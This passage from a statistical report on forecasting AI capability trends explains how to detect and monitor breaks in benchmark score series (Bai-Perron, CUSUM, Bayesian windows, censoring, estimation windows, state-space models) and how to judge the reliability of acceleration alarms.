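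A longer record may have several breaks. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the method of Bai and Perron, which chooses all the break dates together to minimize the total squared error. The search is manageable because a computer can fit each possible segment once and then find the best combination. A series of n scores has at most n(n + 1)/2 segments, or 153 for the 17 record-setting models in Epoch AI's analysis of 2021 to 2025.

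Casini and Perron recommend testing first for any breaks, up to a maximum of about five, and then for one more break at a time. A test for a single break can miss a speed-up that later reverses, because the first and last segments have the same slope. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning gave only a temporary boost. Locating one break and holding its date fixed while looking for the next can fail when the breaks are in a linear trend.

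Allowing more breaks leaves fewer scores in each segment. Casini and Perron also warn that strongly correlated errors cause false positives, and that a change in the amount of noise can look like a change in the trend. Capability indices are vulnerable to the second problem, since Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 is more than three times as wide as its interval for o1.

Sometimes the evidence for a break is strong but the date remains vague. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) deals with this by reporting a window of dates. Let P be the probability that a window w periods long contains a break. Its rule is to report the window if

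P > [c₁ + κ(w − 1)] / (c₀ + c₁)

where c₁ is the cost of a false report, c₀ is the cost of missing a real break, and κ is the cost of each extra period of vagueness. With the paper's default costs (1, 1 and 1/3), a single date needs a probability of 50% and a three-period window needs 83%. If missing a break were three times as costly as a false report, a single date would need only 25%. A safety team and an investor could therefore look at the same scores and reasonably disagree about whether to act.

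### Monitoring as scores arrive

Rerunning a test after every release increases the chance of a false alarm, as the Bank of England paper *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* explains. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) shows that a test designed to be run once will, if repeated indefinitely, report a nonexistent break with probability one.

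One of their remedies is cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitoring, which in its simplest form works as follows:

1. Fit a line to a period that seems stable, and freeze it.
2. Record how far each new score lies above or below the frozen line.
3. Add up these errors.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum crosses a boundary, set in advance so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays at, say, 5%.

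Forecast errors tend to cancel while the old trend holds, but after the slope rises they all have the same sign and keep growing. The table continues the quarterly example, with the line frozen after the first eight scores.

| Quarters after the break | Expected sum of errors (points) | Standard deviation of the sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
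| 4 | 33.0 | 8.9 | 3.7 |

Dividing the 5% equally among eight planned checks gives a simple boundary of 2.7 standard deviations. The average path crosses this boundary in the third quarter. By then, most of the uncertainty comes from the frozen line, because its slope is estimated from eight scores. A longer stable history therefore helps here, although it hardly helped when comparing two separate slopes. The sum also grows after a jump in level, so an alarm means that the old line no longer fits, but it doesn't distinguish a changed slope from a changed level.

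### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues tested a cruder detection method on artificial data. They simulated models whose capability followed a known trend, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and rebuilt the index from those scores. They then fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, using the break date that fit best, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

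When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long, whereas a fourfold or eightfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a twofold one.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. It is probably both fast and prone to false alarms because it reacts to small differences, which are often noise. If growth of 0.55 units a year doubles, the extra gain after three months is only 0.14 units, or about 3 points on the public index, which is roughly the margin of error for a single frontier model such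 as Claude Fable 5.

How much to believe an alarm depends on how common real accelerations are. If p is the probability of an acceleration before the alarm, d the chance of detecting a real one and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(real | alarm) = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

The table assumes that d is 90%.

| Probability before the alarm | f = 14% | f = 38% | f = 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
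| 5% | 25% | 11% | 8% |
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 25% | 68% | 44% | 36% |

If one period in ten contains a real doubling, an alarm at the average false-alarm rate is right about 21% of the time. Alarms would be right more often than wrong only if the false-alarm rate were below 10%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability of a doubling from 10% to under 2%. A second alarm from an independent measure would raise the probability from 21% to 38%, but capability measures share so many kinds of task that the actual increase would be smaller.

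Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation. They call it ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the literature on sequential testing, which includes CUSUM monitoring.

### Correcting for the limits of a test

If the test caused the bend, the simplest correction is to convert the scores to logits with an estimated ceiling, as in the SWE-bench Verified example, and fit a weighted line to the logits. On a 500-question test with a ceiling of 95%, sampling error is 0.09 logits at a score of 50% and 0.58 at 93%, so the higher score should get about 1/38 the weight of the lower one. The result depends on the assumed ceiling, so the forecast should cover a range of plausible ones.

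The plateau forecast in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* shows the risk of estimating a ceiling from the curve alone. Its S-shaped curves gave nearly the same time horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. That plateau is hard to reconcile with METR's November update.

When a result is only a lower limit, such as "at least 16 hours", the right approach is to treat it as censored. An ordinary score pulls the line towards itself from both sides. A censored one contributes only the probability that the true value is above the limit:

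P(true value > limit) = Φ[(m − c)/s]

Here m is the value on the line, c is the limit, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose s is half a doubling. A line that puts the model at 8 hours gives the result "at least 16 hours" a probability of 2%, so the result is strong evidence against that line. Lines that put the model at 35 hours and at 100 hours both give that result a probability of almost 1, so it can't help to choose between them.

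Once a test saturates, only harder tasks can show whether the slope has changed. To put the old and new tests on the same scale, testers need several models with middling scores on both, so they should run the new test before the old one saturates. Any error in the estimated difference in difficulty between the tests shifts every later score by the same amount. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across models, using four models leaves a standard error of 0.25 logits. When progress is one logit a year, an error of that size would look like a sudden gain or loss of three months when the new test is introduced. Harder tasks are also expensive to write and check.

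### Reading the transcripts of a saturated test

If nobody has built a harder test yet, the way models solve tasks on a saturated one may still reveal differences in their ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examined this with past models in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and used seven or eight models from one half-year to predict the ability of eight models from the next. It treated the tasks that the three best earlier models all solved as the "saturated" set, and used the remaining, harder tasks to measure the true abilities it was trying to predict.

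The prediction methods used only correct solutions to saturated tasks, so they could not infer a model's capability from its score. In the most successful method, a language model compared two correct transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. It received each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of any preference for the first or second position. The method converted these judgments into a capability estimate using comparisons among the earlier models, whose abilities were known.

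For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26 with transcripts and 1.37 for a baseline without them. This is a 5.3-fold reduction, but the typical error in capability units fell only about 2.3-fold. The baseline gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones, which amounts to forecasting no progress, so a simple trend line would probably have done better. The result therefore shows that transcripts contain information about ability, but not how much they would improve an ordinary forecast.

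The method worked best in programming and cybersecurity, the two areas where models use tools over many steps. In science and mathematics its advantage over the baseline was not statistically significant. Many developers hide their models' reasoning, and removing it from the transcripts raised the error three- to fourfold in every area except mathematics. Even with reasoning hidden for every model, the method beat the baseline on all six closed models in the programming test, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

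The method failed worst when the trend changed. Using models from late 2024 as judges and references, it underestimated the mathematical ability of early-2025 reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The best model's ability had risen by only about 1.5 units between the two half-years, so a forecaster relying on this method would have missed the change. The squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models, against 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar style of the transcripts explains only part of it.

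The results were weaker in two further checks. The main definition of saturation let weaker models fail some of the "saturated" tasks. When a task counted as saturated only if all eight earlier models solved it, the method's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 65%, and in science the method did worse than the baseline. The error also rose with older reference models. For early-2026 models in science, it was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since comparing every pair cost $55 to $105 per half-year of models.

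### Modelling the drivers separately

If the pace of AI progress has really changed, the most informative correction is to forecast compute and algorithms separately and combine them with Ho and colleagues' equation. This requires data that developers rarely publish, and the estimated split between compute and algorithms depends on the method as well as the model family. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for algorithms is 0.30 units a year. It falls to 0.21 if they estimate the effect of compute from all models with known or estimated training compute, and rises to 0.37 if they run a regression on compute and date together.

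### How much old data to keep

Without good data on the drivers, the forecaster has to decide which scores to fit. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding all data from before the break is often a mistake. Old data bias the forecast towards the old trend, but they also make it less noisy. Keeping them helps most when the break is small and there are few observations after it.

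The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in forecasting the trend one year ahead for the quarterly example with four later scores, when the true slope ratio is 1 (no break), 1.2 or 1.85.

| Method | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all twelve scores | 1.7 points | 3.7 points | 13.9 points |
| One line through the four later scores | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
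| Two lines that meet at the known break | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Average of the first and third methods | 2.3 points | 2.8 points | 7.3 points |

Using only the later scores is safe against a large break, but it is the worst method if the break is small. One line through everything forecasts better than two joined lines whenever the true change in slope is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, 0.73 points a quarter here. So ignoring a real break can be the right choice for forecasting. (The third method would do worse if there had been a jump or if the date were wrong.)

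Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a minimum window of two to three times the number of parameters, or four to six scores for a line. To choose among longer windows, a forecaster can hold back the latest scores, fit lines from different starting dates, and see which line predicts those scores best. But that leaves the most valuable scores out of the fit, and there may be only four. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory rule for choosing the window. It also notes that, in the financial crisis, forecasters' short windows left out earlier turbulence. A window that starts with GPT-5 likewise leaves out the year after GPT-4, when the record barely rose.

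### Letting the slope drift

The same review distinguishes rare, large breaks from frequent, small ones. After a large break, the best weights are constant within each period and change in a step at the break. If the slope changes a little all the time, the best weights decline smoothly with age. A state-space model, which treats the true level and slope as hidden quantities that change over time, handles the second case:

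score(t) = level(t) + noise

level(t + 1) = level(t) + slope(t)

slope(t + 1) = slope(t) + drift

With each new score, the model updates its estimates of both the level and the slope, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a break date. Its long-range intervals are also more realistic, because they allow for the slope to keep changing after the last score. If the slope changes randomly each quarter with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, those changes alone give the forecast a standard deviation of 1.9 points after one year, 5.9 after two and 11.2 after three.

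The size of the drift is hard to set because a dozen scores can barely determine it. If it is too small, the model takes many quarters to adjust to a sharp break. Setting it too large makes the model follow every unusually good release. Epoch AI tested eight curves on later data, which suggests choosing the drift size in a similar way, by comparing how well several sizes predict scores that weren't used to fit the model.

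### Averaging forecasts with and without a break

Pesaran and Timmermann also propose averaging forecasts from different windows, with equal weights or with more weight on those that have predicted better. This needs no estimate of the break date, and they expect it to work better than a single window when breaks are fairly small. In the table above, the average is the best of the four methods when the slope ratio is 1.2. When the ratio is 1.85, its error is twice that of the two joined lines, because the average still gives weight to windows that include data from before the break.

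The weights can also come from the probability of a break. If an alarm leaves a 21% chance that the slope has risen from 3.9 to 7.2 points a quarter, the forecast gain for the next year is

0.79 × 15.6 + 0.21 × 28.8 ≈ 18.4 points

That average minimises the expected squared error, but neither scenario predicts a gain of about 18 points. Someone preparing for the faster scenario needs to see the 28.8 points and the 21% separately.
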